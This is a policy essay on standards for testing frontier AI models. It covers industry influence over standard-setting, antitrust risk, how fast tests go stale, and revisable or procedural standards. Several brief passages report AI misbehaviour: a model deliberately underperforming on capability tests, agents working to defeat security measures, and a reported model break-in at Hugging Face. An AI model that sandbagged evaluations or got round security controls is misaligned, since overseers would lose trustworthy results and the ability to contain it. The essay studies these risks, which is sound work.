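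The NSA could use commitments without declassifying anything. If it published one for each version of its benchmark and threshold, a cleared inspector could later confirm that two rival companies had faced the same test. The agency would also find it harder to adjust the threshold quietly for a favoured company. But a commitment does not show that the test items are good. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (2024) points out that a proven score on an unknown dataset carries no information by itself, and suggests adding proofs of facts about the data. Such proofs could show how many items there are or that none repeats, but an expert would still have to read the items to judge whether they measure the danger.

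## Who writes the standards and whom they favour

Many people who could judge whether a test measures a danger work for AI developers or need a developer's permission to test its models. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* notes that expertise in frontier testing has increasingly moved into private companies. So the people best qualified to write a standard often have a stake in what it requires. Critics worry that this favours leading developers and established evaluators, whose methods could become the standard.

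On 15 September 2026 OpenAI said it was working with two other incumbents, Anthropic and Google, on a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) relays a report that they hoped to launch it by early 2027, without government oversight. The Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA) would set standards for testing models before release and certify outside auditors. It is modelled on FINRA, through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves. Unlike SAFA as planned, FINRA answers to the Securities and Exchange Commission.

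### How a company's method becomes the standard

Developers can influence standards because they know their own models best and control access to them before release. Outsiders usually see an unreleased model only under a non-disclosure agreement, one release at a time, so public bodies learn much of what they know about frontier testing from the companies they might regulate. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), Britain's AI Security Institute says that it plans to work with developers on best practice that could later inform formal standards, and that it does not seek to impose requirements itself.

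Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, who took part in European standard-setting for a long time, says in Corporate Europe Observatory's *Bias baked in* (2025) that drafting often starts with an empty page and a call for contributions. A company that already has an internal policy can therefore shape the draft from the start. It also has a reason to, because the closer the standard is to its policy, the less it has to change. SAFA would start in much the same way. It would turn the companies' earlier voluntary commitments into specific standards of practice, according to 金融界's *谷歌、OpenAI与Anthropic据称推进组建AI安全标准机构，暂定名前沿AI标准局* (2026).

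Suppliers of assessment tools also gain influence. The National Fair Housing Alliance used an AI model to judge whether other language models steer home buyers by race. Its *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026) warns that such a test breaks if the supplier withdraws the judge model. A standard that named a commercial model as judge would give that model's owner some control over everyone's assessments.

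In the EU, companies that follow an officially endorsed "harmonised standard" are presumed to comply with the law. A committee called JTC 21 is writing such standards for the EU's AI Act. Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group, identified 143 people who claimed to be involved. Corporations employed 54 of them and consultancies 24, together 55 percent. Another 23 came from universities and think tanks, and 13 from civil society. A multinational can join the national delegation of every country where it has a branch. One anonymous expert recalled that people representing seven countries voiced similar opinions and turned out to have the same line manager.

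The group found these people largely through their own online posts, so the sample may not be representative. The committee is also more varied than the count might suggest. ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) records about 200 registered participants at a plenary in November 2025, including representatives of consumer groups, trade unions and small businesses. More importantly, these standards cover "high-risk" uses of AI, such as in education and the workplace, but not dangerous capability assessment. The figures therefore show how companies can gain influence on a committee, but not that anyone has weakened a test for dangerous capabilities.

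The EU deals with frontier models mainly through its code of practice for general-purpose AI. Independent experts chaired the drafting, and around 1,000 participants could comment. But the European Commission also arranged separate workshops between the chairs and the model developers. The developers could use these workshops to correct technical mistakes or to press for weaker wording, and a list of attendees would not show which they did.

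Funding influences standards more slowly. The Frontier Model Forum began with Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI as members. The Decoder reported that they and philanthropic partners were committing more than $10 million to a new AI Safety Fund. The Forum's *Annual Report FY24 FY25* (2025) says more than $10 million has since gone to research through its partnership with the fund. Some of this work might not exist without the money, but a researcher who hopes for a second grant has a reason to avoid questions the members would dislike. Abdu and Jacobs (2026), in *AI Evaluation and the Standards Metaphor*, point out that powerful companies in other industries have tried to control the research behind standards through funding and committee seats.

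Some of the lobbying is public. In 2024 the Frontier Model Forum became a founding member of the American testing institute's consortium and sent the government comments on managing misuse and on chemical and biological AI models. It testified before a House subcommittee in June 2026. Anyone can compare such comments with the final guidance, but private meetings are much harder to check. Incumbents also disagree among themselves. 李 reports in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* that a White House plan for a public-private regulator stalled after the heads of Meta and Nvidia publicly opposed it.

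Finally, people move between companies and public bodies. The three companies have reportedly approached Sriram Krishnan to run SAFA. He was a White House AI adviser until June 2026 and previously a venture capitalist. 李 lists Beth Barnes of METR and Paul Christiano as possible scientific advisers. Christiano advises the government's testing centre and sits on the board of OpenAI's foundation. SAFA's organisers had not yet approached everyone on the list. Such overlaps are hard to avoid in a small field, and people who move bring useful knowledge with them. But an official who hopes for a job in the industry may hesitate to write a rule it dislikes.

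Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) interviewed 17 AI policy experts for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, a study of regulatory capture, in which an industry bends regulation to its own interests. Fifteen of the experts said companies influence policy through agenda-setting, and 13 named advocacy. The experts worried mainly that capture would lead to weak regulation or none. These are informed opinions and don't measure how much any rule changed.

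### Familiar, costly and weak rules

Incumbents who write a standard may gain nothing from it. If they do gain, they could do so in any of three ways, each of which needs a different remedy.

The mildest way a standard can favour the companies that write it is by matching what they already do, which can happen without anyone intending it. If the standard requires a certain software toolkit, a company that already uses the toolkit can comply at once, while a newcomer has to rebuild its tests.

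A standard can also raise rivals' costs. Salop and Scheffman (1983), in *Raising Rivals' Costs*, showed that a company can profit from a rule that makes its own business more expensive. If it keeps selling about as much as before, it gains when

$$\Delta p > \Delta c$$

where $\Delta p$ is the rise in the price it can charge and $\Delta c$ is the rise in its own cost per unit. Take an incumbent that sells $1 billion of access to its models each year, and a rule that costs it $10 million. If the rule costs its rivals proportionately more and they raise their prices, the incumbent might be able to charge 3 percent more without losing customers. It would then take in an extra $30 million and end up $20 million ahead. A one-off testing fee works differently, since a rival that has already paid it has little reason to change its prices. Such a fee protects incumbents mainly by keeping small developers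 out.

The standard can also be so weak that incumbents pass without changing anything. They would then have an official certificate to show customers and courts, and legislators might think the problem was solved.

Critics of industry influence sometimes treat a strict proposal as an attempt to shut out rivals and a lenient one as an attempt to avoid regulation. On that reasoning, no proposal from an incumbent could ever count as honest. More specific observations would help to distinguish self-interest from expertise:

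| Effect | Would suggest self-interest | Would suggest honest expertise |
|---|---|---|
| Matches incumbents' methods | The standard excludes a different method that finds the same dangers | The excluded method misses abilities that models are known to have |
| Raises rivals' costs | Incumbents oppose a cheaper test that works equally well | They support free public tests for small developers |
| Is weak enough to pass | Thresholds sit just above the incumbents' current results and rise with them | The standard forces an incumbent to delay a model or add safeguards |

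A rule can be costly and weak at once, for instance if it demands a great deal of paperwork and little evidence of safety.

The Frontier Model Forum's 2025 report on capability assessments gives some evidence on the first and last rows. It draws mainly on members' practices, but it accepts that any method that rigorously links evidence to conclusions about safety may be equally valid. It also advises developers to err towards including too many models for further testing, because missing a dangerous ability is worse than running an extra test. This looks more like expertise than an attempt to exclude anyone. But the report lets each developer select its own method, which does little to prevent developers from choosing tests that favour them.

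The more immediate risk with SAFA is probably that it will be too weak. Its organisers have not said how it would enforce its rules, and a voluntary body can't easily penalise a company that declines to join. But voluntary rules could become mandatory. In July, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a standards body whose reviews would be voluntary at first and later become a condition of releasing a model in the United States. If that happened with SAFA, the method its founders chose for themselves would bind everyone else too.

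### Developers who fit the methods badly

Developers of open-weight models have the most obvious reason to worry about who writes the standards. 李 reports that SAFA's first round of assessments would probably leave out Meta and many open-model developers, although its standards could apply to them later if their models became capable enough. Some people in the industry fear that these developers will find it hard to take part in writing the standards.

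Methods designed for closed services often depend on the developer being able to monitor users and withdraw a model. A standard that gives credit for monitoring will favour hosted models. This is partly justified, since nobody can recall published weights, but it becomes unfair when the standard requires evidence that only a hosted service can produce. An open-weight developer can't show that it blocks dangerous users, but it might be able to show that its model still can't help them after determined fine-tuning. A standard should accept that evidence if it supports the same conclusion about danger.

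The Frontier Model Forum recommends separating the people who assess a model from those who develop it, which a large company can easily do but a university team of five can't. Such a team may also lack access to an older model suitable for the Forum's comparative assessments, and would then need a more expensive kind of assessment. An outside assessor could solve both problems if someone other than the team paid for the work.

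Foreign developers and governments may reject the standard. The Council on Foreign Relations expects allies in Brussels, London, Seoul and Tokyo to be reluctant to let an industry-funded American body set international standards. A Chinese company would have even more reason to refuse if it had to submit unreleased models to a body close to American intelligence agencies. If the United States then barred models from companies that refused, American incumbents would face less competition at home, while people elsewhere could still download the barred models.

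### When the government holds the pen

Putting a public agency in charge would reduce the companies' direct control, but officials have their own interests. A government may want its country's models to look safe, or a disfavoured company's models to look dangerous. It may also want to avoid results that could slow investment.

ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story of 8 November, reports that officials at CAISSI, the American testing centre, had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The centre had stopped publishing its research and had no permanent leader. One director had lasted only days in April, and the next resigned after a few months. Critics feared that the White House might politicise the centre's decisions, or that its findings might be altered or muted to suit the industry.

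The story relies on two anonymous former officials and gives no example of an altered result. Others told the Associated Press that being closer to the president could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. The centre receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that three of the centre's senior officials would move to the White House. An unnamed White House official attributed the move to poor coordination with the Commerce Department.

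That may be a good reason for the move, but it doesn't explain why the centre stopped publishing. If it published its methods and results, outsiders could at least look for signs of political pressure. Without that information, they couldn't tell a weak test written to please a president from a good one. The NSA's classified benchmark has the same problem, although the agency has a better case for secrecy.

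### Agreements among competitors

Private standards carry an antitrust risk that public ones largely avoid. Antitrust law forbids competitors to agree on prices or to restrict what they sell, and some safety rules come close to this. Companies that agree only on how to measure hacking ability can still compete on everything else, but if they agree not to release any model above a certain score, they have in effect agreed on when to sell a product. A scheme for certifying auditors falls in between, since it could shut out a competent auditor that the founders dislike.

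Chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI on 18 September 2026, alleging that the companies' leaders made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting slower AI development (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*). Three of the four defendants are the companies planning SAFA. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver to cover safety talks, while OpenAI's Sam Altman had said that safety work need not wait for one. The allegation is unproven, but the threat of a lawsuit could discourage companies from agreeing on anything stricter than a method of measurement.

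The US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, asked antitrust experts about this in *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026). Most who answered opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Guidance seems the better choice for standards too. Regulators could allow companies to discuss threat models, test methods and incidents, and warn them against discussing prices or release dates. A broad exemption would make it harder for an excluded rival to challenge the standard in court.

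Even without an exemption, antitrust law offers rivals only limited protection. American courts generally allow competitors to lobby the government together, even if they hope the resulting law will hurt a rival. Companies that would risk antitrust liability by agreeing among themselves on an expensive test can therefore ask Congress to require it.

### The case for involving incumbents

A standard written without incumbents could miss dangers, because they know more than anyone about how to elicit their models' abilities. Strict rules would also apply to them first, because they build the most capable models. SAFA's founders would apparently be among the first companies it assessed, while many of their open-model rivals would not.

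Without a common standard, each company keeps writing its own. Abdu and Jacobs argue that this already gives companies much of the authority that a standard would confer. In other industries, people usually agree on a standard first and then design tests for it. AI companies publish tests first, and policymakers treat them as if they were agreed standards, although nobody outside the companies had to consent to them. Abdu and Jacobs do not think that making the tests more like formal standards would solve the problem by itself, and they want public deliberation about goals to come before the tests.

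In a letter drawing on their experience, the fair housing alliance and 17 other groups welcomed NIST's effort to make evaluations more consistent, but wrote that the most consequential decisions concern what to measure and why. They were asking for tests of discrimination, but their argument also applies to hazards. An expert on hacking can explain how to measure a model's ability to attack a network, but has no special authority to decide how much risk the public should accept. It would make sense for incumbents to advise heavily on elicitation and scoring, and to have much less say over threat models and thresholds.

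### Which safeguards would help

Balanced voting is the most familiar safeguard. FINRA requires public members of its board to outnumber industry members, but the Council on Foreign Relations warns of "composition drift", in which the public members' own conflicts of interest gradually move the board away from public priorities. Limiting each company to one vote would have a small effect. In the European count, Microsoft, IBM and Huawei had four current representatives each, and Amazon, Philips and DEKRA had two each. Counting each of these six companies once would lower the combined share of corporations and consultancies only from 55 to about 50 percent. Reserving seats for other groups would change the balance more, if someone paid those groups for the months of drafting.

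A chance to comment on a standard gives outsiders less influence than a vote would. The Frontier Model Forum is taking public comments until 21 December on a draft framework about jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting past a model's safeguards. It will then review the comments in consultation with its members, so the companies the framework concerns will help decide which criticisms to accept.

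Public funding would also reduce companies' influence over the standards. The Council on Foreign Relations compares evaluators paid by AI companies with the credit-rating agencies that bond issuers paid before the 2008 financial crisis. It proposes that only money from neutral sources should fund the work of defining "safe" and "tested", while companies pay for shared testing infrastructure. This division is sensible because a company gains less from paying for servers than from deciding what counts as a pass. But CAISI is publicly funded, and its small budget and changes of leadership show that public money doesn't guarantee independence. Fixing funding for several years would make it harder for companies or politicians to punish evaluators for unwelcome results.

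Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman, asking the European Commission to publish the affiliations of standards committee members, make consultants name their clients and release the minutes. Defending its supervision, the Commission replied that seven officials observe the committee, that the committee must report every six months on whether small companies and civil society can take part effectively, and that the Commission can refuse to endorse a finished standard. But it acknowledged that it held no documents showing the experts' affiliations and that it may not interfere with a standard's technical content. An official who suspected that a company had weakened a clause would therefore have trouble finding out who proposed the change. Publishing each proposed change with the proposer's employer and client would make this much easier, though participants might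 become less frank.

The standard could also accept several methods. A developer could then use a cheaper test, or one better suited to open weights, if it found the same dangers. This would limit the advantage of incumbents whose own method became the standard, but it could also let developers once again choose the tests that favour them. To prevent that, someone other than the developer should approve each method before the developer sees its results. The reviewer could try the method on older models whose abilities other assessors have established, and reject it if it misses too many of those abilities. An incumbent's method should have to pass the same trial.

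## How standards can fix methods too early, and how they can be revised

A method that finds every known ability in older models may miss the abilities of newer ones, so any approved method will eventually need replacing. In 2023 a regulator could reasonably have required written questions about hacking, because few models could work on a computer by themselves for long. Critics of early standardization worry that the regulator would still require those questions today.

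### How a method becomes hard to change

Laws and contracts often name one edition of a standard, and US federal regulations have to. When an agency incorporates an outside standard by reference, it adopts only the edition it has approved, and it must amend the regulation to adopt a later one. If a new edition corrects a scoring fault, companies still have to run the faulty version until the agency amends the regulation.

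Testing firms then build software and train staff around the method. In the earlier example, a set of hacking tasks cost $500,000 to build and $50,000 to run on one model. A firm that already has the old set would spend $500,000 to test ten more models with it, or $1 million if it first built a new set. The new test has to be good enough to justify the extra $500,000. Firms whose own method became the standard have further reasons to keep it.

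Changing a test also means that new scores cannot be compared directly with earlier ones. An assessor can then clear a new model for scoring below an older one only after someone runs the new test on the older model, which its developer may have withdrawn by then.

Legal protection may be the strongest reason a bad test stays in place. A developer that passes a prescribed test can tell a court that it did what the regulator asked. If the developer also runs a newer test, passing adds little to this defence, but failing creates evidence that it knew about a danger. The developer therefore has a reason to defend the old test and avoid running a newer one.

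### Whether the science is ready

Apollo Research's *We Need A 'Science of Evals'* (2024) divided the growth of a field into nascent, maturing and mature stages, and called only a mature field "ready for law". In a mature field, people broadly agree on how to test and have defined what follows from a given result. Apollo considered AI evaluation nascent, mainly because trivial changes could shift scores so much. One study it cited found that prompt formatting could shift the accuracy of some open models by up to 76 points. Anthropic had found that small formatting changes, such as relabelling answer (A) as (1), could change accuracy by about 5 points.

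Some of this evidence is out of date. In the governments' joint exercise of 2025, changing the prompt had no significant effect on hacking scores, although token budgets became a much bigger problem soon afterwards. Apollo's comparison with aviation also supports early rules more strongly than Apollo suggested. Apollo dates aviation's mature stage from about 1960, but Congress passed the Air Commerce Act in 1926, when by Apollo's account the field was only starting to mature. Under that law, the government licensed pilots and certified aircraft decades before safety standards had much statistical backing.

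Weidinger, Raji and colleagues (2025), in *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems*, criticise AI researchers for building benchmarks quickly and expecting them to be obsolete within months, whereas a science refines its measures over time. In other fields this refinement changed what people measured as well as how. Early road safety concentrated on drivers' mistakes, through driving lessons, licences and laws against drunk driving. Accidents kept increasing, and attention moved to "crashworthiness", or how well a car's design protects people in a crash. European rules later extended the idea to pedestrians and cyclists. A safety standard based on the best driving test of 1930 would have missed the effect of car design.

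The same history is also an argument against waiting. Congress authorized federal safety standards for cars in 1966, and regulators kept revising what counted as a safe car for decades. Weidinger and colleagues cite an official estimate that about 613,500 lives were saved between 1960 and 2012. Mandatory standards can't explain all of that, since the estimate begins before the law. But the standards evidently did not stop people from improving the measures.

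*Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) identifies the assumptions an assessor must make before treating a low score as evidence of safety. These are that the assessor has considered every relevant route to harm and brought out enough of the model's ability, and that a model that fails the test cannot do the same damage another way, such as by tricking an employee instead of exploiting a software flaw.

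Barnett and Thiergart, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, think assessors might be able to justify these assumptions for misuse by people. In that case, an assessor has to anticipate only what human attackers would think of, and can use advantages that most attackers lack, such as a version of the model without safety training. For a model acting on its own, they see no clear way to justify them, because the model might find routes that no human has considered or deliberately underperform. A standard test for hacking misuse will therefore probably be ready well before one for loss of control.

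Because the science is immature, Apollo wanted researchers to develop it further. Barnett and Thiergart also consider it immature, but they don't think rules should wait for it to improve. They want the law to make developers publish and justify their assumptions, have outside experts review them, and halt development if the justification is inadequate.

Only part of the problem is scientific. The review of open problems by Ziosi and colleagues classifies each one as a lack of consensus, a conflict with established risk management, or poor implementation of things people already agree on. Of the eight problems it lists under internal testing, outside assessment and monitoring after release, only four are a lack of consensus, and two are poor implementation. Those two are keeping outside assessors independent and giving companies an incentive to monitor released models, and more research on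 test design would not solve either.

| Subject | What most assessors and policies accept | What remains unsettled |
|---|---|---|
| Threats | Assessments should cover biological weapons and hacking | How to find routes to harm without a precedent |
| Elicitation | A low score may reflect a small budget or poor tools | How to show that elicitation was adequate |
| From score to risk | A capability is not the same thing as a risk | How to combine test scores with other evidence to estimate risk |
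| Outside assessors | Some models need independent assessment | How much access assessors need, and what they should publish |
| After release | Developers should monitor how people use the model | How to link usage and incidents to earlier test results |

Legislators agree on some of this too. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds four measures that recur in American and international legislation, including a safety framework that developers must regularly update. But it notes that modest bills modelled on industry practice became law while more demanding ones failed. So the agreement partly reflects what companies were already willing to do, which makes it fairly weak evidence that the measures work.

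### How far models move between revisions

Suppose that the length of task a model can complete, measured in human working time, doubles every $d$ months, and that a committee revises a standard every $r$ months. Between revisions, the length grows by a factor of

$$2^{r/d}$$

With $d = 6$ and $r = 36$, this is 64. By the next revision, a test designed for models that could do one-hour tasks would be used on models that could do 64-hour tasks.

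Recent estimates of $d$ are below six months. In January, METR (2026) estimated that the length of software tasks that models complete half the time had doubled every 131 days (about 4.3 months) since 2023. At that rate, task length grows by a factor of about 330 in three years. AISI's estimate of 4.7 months for hacking tasks gives a factor of about 200.

Because $d$ is in the exponent, small errors in it change the three-year factor a lot. METR's previous set of tasks gave a central estimate of 165 days for the doubling time, with a range from 129 to 211. The factor is 99 at 165 days, 360 at 129 days, and 37 at 211 days.

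*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time of models' time horizons changed by less than 10 percent in every variation, but a systematic error could make the task lengths too long or too short by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time is steadier because an error that makes every task look twice as long also doubles every model's time horizon, leaving the growth rate from one model to the next unchanged. A committee can therefore be more confident about how often to revise a test than about where to set a threshold in hours.

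The formula also treats every doubling as an equal step, which is doubtful. According to *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026), going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was much easier for models than going from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks, though both are tenfold increases.

Progress may be slower on real work than on benchmarks. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared projections based on METR's benchmark with figures from inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80 percent success rate, the projected task lengths were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. OpenAI's figure also grew more slowly from June to October than projected. If this is right, a test made of messy real tasks would stay useful longer than the formula suggests.

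METR found that capabilities are now advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range from 1.3 to 3 times, as Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR used a general index of capability, not task length, but if the doubling time for task length also halved, its growth factor between revisions would be squared, from 64 to 4,096.

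A committee can turn the formula round to decide on a schedule. To keep growth between revisions below a factor of $K$, it must revise the test every

$$r = d\log_2 K$$

months. At METR's rate, keeping growth below fourfold means a revision about every nine months.

Tests with percentage scores become outdated in another way, because the scores can't rise above 100. The Remote Labor Index gives AI agents real freelance projects and counts how often the result is at least as good as a professional's. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., October 2025) reported a best score of 2.5 percent. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported 41.3 percent for Claude Fable 5.2. The index is not a hazard test, but it shows how quickly a threshold can become useless. If a regulator in 2025 had required extra safeguards above 10 percent, no model would have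 come close. Thirteen months later, the rule would have treated Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, at about 21 percent, the same as Claude Fable 5.2, which scored about twice as high. On ARC-AGI-3's standard setup, the best score rose from under 1 percent to 70.3 percent in eight months.

It also becomes harder to tell how far a test has fallen behind. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) describes predicting in January that the longest measured task length would be about 24 hours by the end of the year. By early March, METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was already about 12 hours, up from about five for a model released two and a half months earlier. Because METR had so few tasks left that the newest models couldn't complete, the 95 percent confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warned in *AI R&D-relevant model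 capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities were also getting harder to measure. If a committee waits for a precise estimate before replacing a test, the old test may no longer be able to provide one.

### How long standards take

ISO, the international standards body, usually takes about three years from a first proposal to a published standard, and reviews each standard at least every five years. In January 2021, Congress asked NIST for a general framework for managing AI risk. NIST published two drafts in 2022 and the final version in January 2023, with a formal review due by 2028. Experts drafted the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI more quickly, starting in autumn 2024 and finishing in July 2025, about two months late.

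| Document | Time to write | Longest planned gap between reviews | Growth in task length over that gap, if it doubles every 131 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO standard | About 3 years | 5 years | 16,000-fold |
| NIST's AI Risk Management Framework | 2 years | 5 years | 16,000-fold |
| EU code of practice | About 9 months | 2 years | 48-fold |
| Developer's framework under California's SB 53 | Up to the developer | 1 year | 7-fold |

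The 16,000-fold figure should not be read as a forecast, because starting from 12 hours it would mean tasks that take nearly a century of full-time work, and the trend could break long before then. But the trend does mean that nobody can write a specific hacking test today and be confident that it will still be useful in five years. NIST's framework can remain useful over a five-year gap because under it organisations measure their risks with tests they choose themselves.

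Drafting time widens the gap, since drafters settle on methods before they publish. Nine months of drafting the EU code, followed by two years without a revision, would bring the growth to about 200-fold.

Late standards can also delay a law. In May 2023 the European Commission asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to write standards supporting the AI Act by the end of April 2025, but they missed the deadline. In October 2025 they agreed to let small groups finish the late drafts and to allow publication without the usual final vote. The next month, the Commission proposed postponing the Act's rules for high-risk uses, such as hiring, to December 2027 at the latest, partly because the standards were not ready. There is little reason to think a committee would agree on dangerous capability tests any faster.

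Drafts can come out much sooner than final standards. NIST published draft guidance on managing the misuse of AI models in July 2024 and a second draft six months later. Assessors can use a draft immediately, although a regulator would find it harder to enforce than a final standard. A company that builds its tests around a draft may also have to rebuild them if the draft changes.

### The parts of a living standard

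A living standard includes procedures for revising it often. Its drafters usually begin by separating lasting principles from the tests that currently satisfy them. The main text might require assessors to give the model the resources a real attacker would have, while an annex specifies the test ranges and token budgets. In July 2025 the annex might have set the budget at 2.5 million tokens, and drafters could have raised it to 50 million a few months later without revising the principle. If the principle is too vague, such as a requirement for "adequate" testing, whoever controls the annex can weaken the whole standard without changing the main text.

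Version numbers let a court or a customer identify which test a model passed. NIST gives its risk framework a two-part number so that readers can distinguish major changes from minor ones. But the label depends on the drafters' judgement, and they may not know how much a change will matter. METR called its revised set of tasks version 1.1, so a contract that automatically accepted "minor updates" would have accepted it. The revision barely changed the estimated doubling time for the whole period since 2019, from 195.8 to 196.5 days, but it reduced the estimate for models since 2023 by a fifth, from 165 days to 131.

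A test with an expiry date lapses unless somebody shows that it still works. ISO sets such dates for its publicly available specifications, which are provisional documents. They last three years, and ISO can extend them once, for up to three more. It must then turn them into another kind of document or withdraw them. An AI test could expire before its replacement is ready, since a single range takes months to build. The regulator might then leave developers without a test or renew the old one out of habit. It could instead keep acting on failures but stop relying on passes. A model that failed the old test would still face extra safeguards, but a pass would no longer count as evidence of safety. This would suit a test that has become too easy, but not one that wrongly flags models because the answers have leaked.

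A regulator might review a test ahead of schedule when any model scores above 80 percent, or when the confidence interval becomes too wide to be useful. In Cotra's example, the upper end of the interval was more than 12 times the lower end. Real incidents can also trigger an early review. Weidinger and colleagues describe how an American database of vaccine side effects helped reveal heart inflammation after Covid vaccination, which led to a warning and new dosage advice for boys aged 12 to 17.

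Each trigger has a weakness. A test whose fault hides a danger will keep producing low scores, so a score trigger will never go off. An incident trigger works only after something has gone wrong. Triggers also make the rules less predictable, because a developer that has spent months preparing for one test may face another just before release. The regulator could reduce this problem by letting models already under assessment finish on the old test, but those models might be the ones that set off the trigger.

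Overlap periods keep past results comparable with new ones. During an overlap, assessors run the old and new tests on the same models and work out how the scores correspond. METR compared the two versions of its tests this way, and its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* still offers the old version's results, data and code. Without the comparison, readers would have seen faster progress under version 1.1 but could not have known whether the models or the tasks had changed.

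An overlap is fairly cheap for hacking tests. In the cost example, running the old tasks adds $50,000 per model, because they are already built. An overlap is much less attractive for an uplift study, where a second trial would cost $1 million. It also fails if the two tests rank models differently, because scores on one then can't be reliably converted to scores on the other. And if passing either test is enough, developers will choose the easier one, so the regulator should act on a failure in either.

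Revisions depend on someone having the authority to change the test without new legislation. Under the EU's AI Act, the Commission can change the amount of training computation above which a general-purpose model faces stricter rules, unless the European Parliament or the member states object. Under California's SB 53, a state department reviews the law's definitions every year but can only recommend changes to the legislature.

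A legislature can also approve the testers and let them choose the tests. California did something like this in September 2026 with SB 813, which sets up a framework for independent verification organisations. An analysis by the California Assembly describes these organisations as auditors able to judge whether a system goes beyond the legal minimum. A verifier could replace a test that is no longer useful in weeks, though verifiers that compete for clients might prefer easy tests.

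Faster changes usually mean that fewer people have a say. The shortcut CEN and CENELEC took removed the final vote, at which national members could have rejected a text. A small developer with nobody following the drafts might learn about a new test only when required to take it. An agency could publish each change for a month of comments, with an exception for changes that fix faults hiding a danger. But developers would dispute what qualifies for the exception, and an agency under pressure could overuse it.

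### What waiting costs

The alternative to a revisable standard is to wait until the science improves. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, calls the choice between acting now and waiting an "evidence dilemma". A government that acts too early may entrench policies that don't work, and one that acts too late leaves people exposed to serious harm.

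The Carnegie report presents SB 53 as a way to ease the dilemma by collecting evidence first. The law "does not prescribe any particular standards", according to a California Assembly analysis of the bill. Large developers must publish their own safety frameworks and report serious incidents to the state. According to the California Legislature's summary, they must also explain how they incorporate national and international standards. The approach comes from *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025). Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar helped lead that report and co-wrote Carnegie's, so the case for SB 53 comes partly from someone who helped design the approach.

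*Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, objects that the law does not require a developer that discovers a catastrophic risk to reduce it. The evidence may also be less useful than Carnegie hopes in its report. The findings in the California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) call for standardized reporting, but developers still choose their own tests, so legislators may receive many results they can't compare and, even after several years, still not know which test to prescribe.

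California revisited its rules within a year of SB 53 taking effect in January 2026. The State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), issued in September, cites AI agents that worked to defeat security measures and apparent attempts to make biological weapons with AI. Kuang (2026), in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*, reports that the order revived parts of a bill Governor Newsom had vetoed two years earlier, including a "kill switch". On 18 November, eight days after the Carnegie report, the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) set out recommendations for baseline standards written by the state, independent testing throughout a model's development, and state power to order an emergency shutdown.

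This somewhat supports gathering evidence first, since the state responded to new evidence within a year. But it is hard to know how much SB 53 contributed. OpenAI publicly disclosed its models' break-in at Hugging Face, and AISI, which is outside California's jurisdiction, reported its own incident. The recommendations are also not yet law. At METR's rate, the length of task that models can complete grew nearly 50-fold in the two years after the veto.

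How long a government should wait depends largely on how long an early mistake would last. Suppose that assessments without a common test miss a share $m_0$ of dangerous models, that an imperfect test available now would miss $m_1$, and that a better one, ready in $T$ years, would miss $m_2$. If adopting the imperfect test delays the better one by $L$ years, and the number of dangerous models stays constant from year to year, early adoption reduces missed dangers overall when

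$$L < T\,\frac{m_0-m_1}{m_1-m_2}$$

With miss rates of 60, 40 and 20 percent and $T = 2$, the delay must be shorter than two years. A regulator that could not replace the first test for five years would face a three-year delay and should have waited, whereas one that could replace it annually should have acted at once. The limit becomes stricter if dangerous models become more common. If their number doubled every year, even a one-year delay would cause more dangerous models to be missed than the early test had caught.

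The calculation assumes there is time to wait for the better test. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that some people expect AI to be able to train a more powerful successor by itself as early as next summer, though it rejects the view that policy can no longer help. If that forecast is even roughly right, a three-year drafting process that began today would finish more than two years too late.

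## Standardizing procedures and reporting instead of specific tests

A procedural standard sets rules for how assessors choose, run and report tests without prescribing the tests themselves. A developer could keep using its own biology questions, for example, but it would have to explain which threat they relate to, how hard it tried to elicit the model's abilities, and what score it would have found alarming. The main attraction of this approach is that procedural rules can stay relevant for longer than specific tests. A prescribed hacking test may be out of date within a year, but a rule that assessors must report their token budgets would probably still make sense in ten. Critics of prescribed tests also have less to object to, because there is no single test for developers to train against or for every assessor to get wrong.

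### One biological assessment, reported in full

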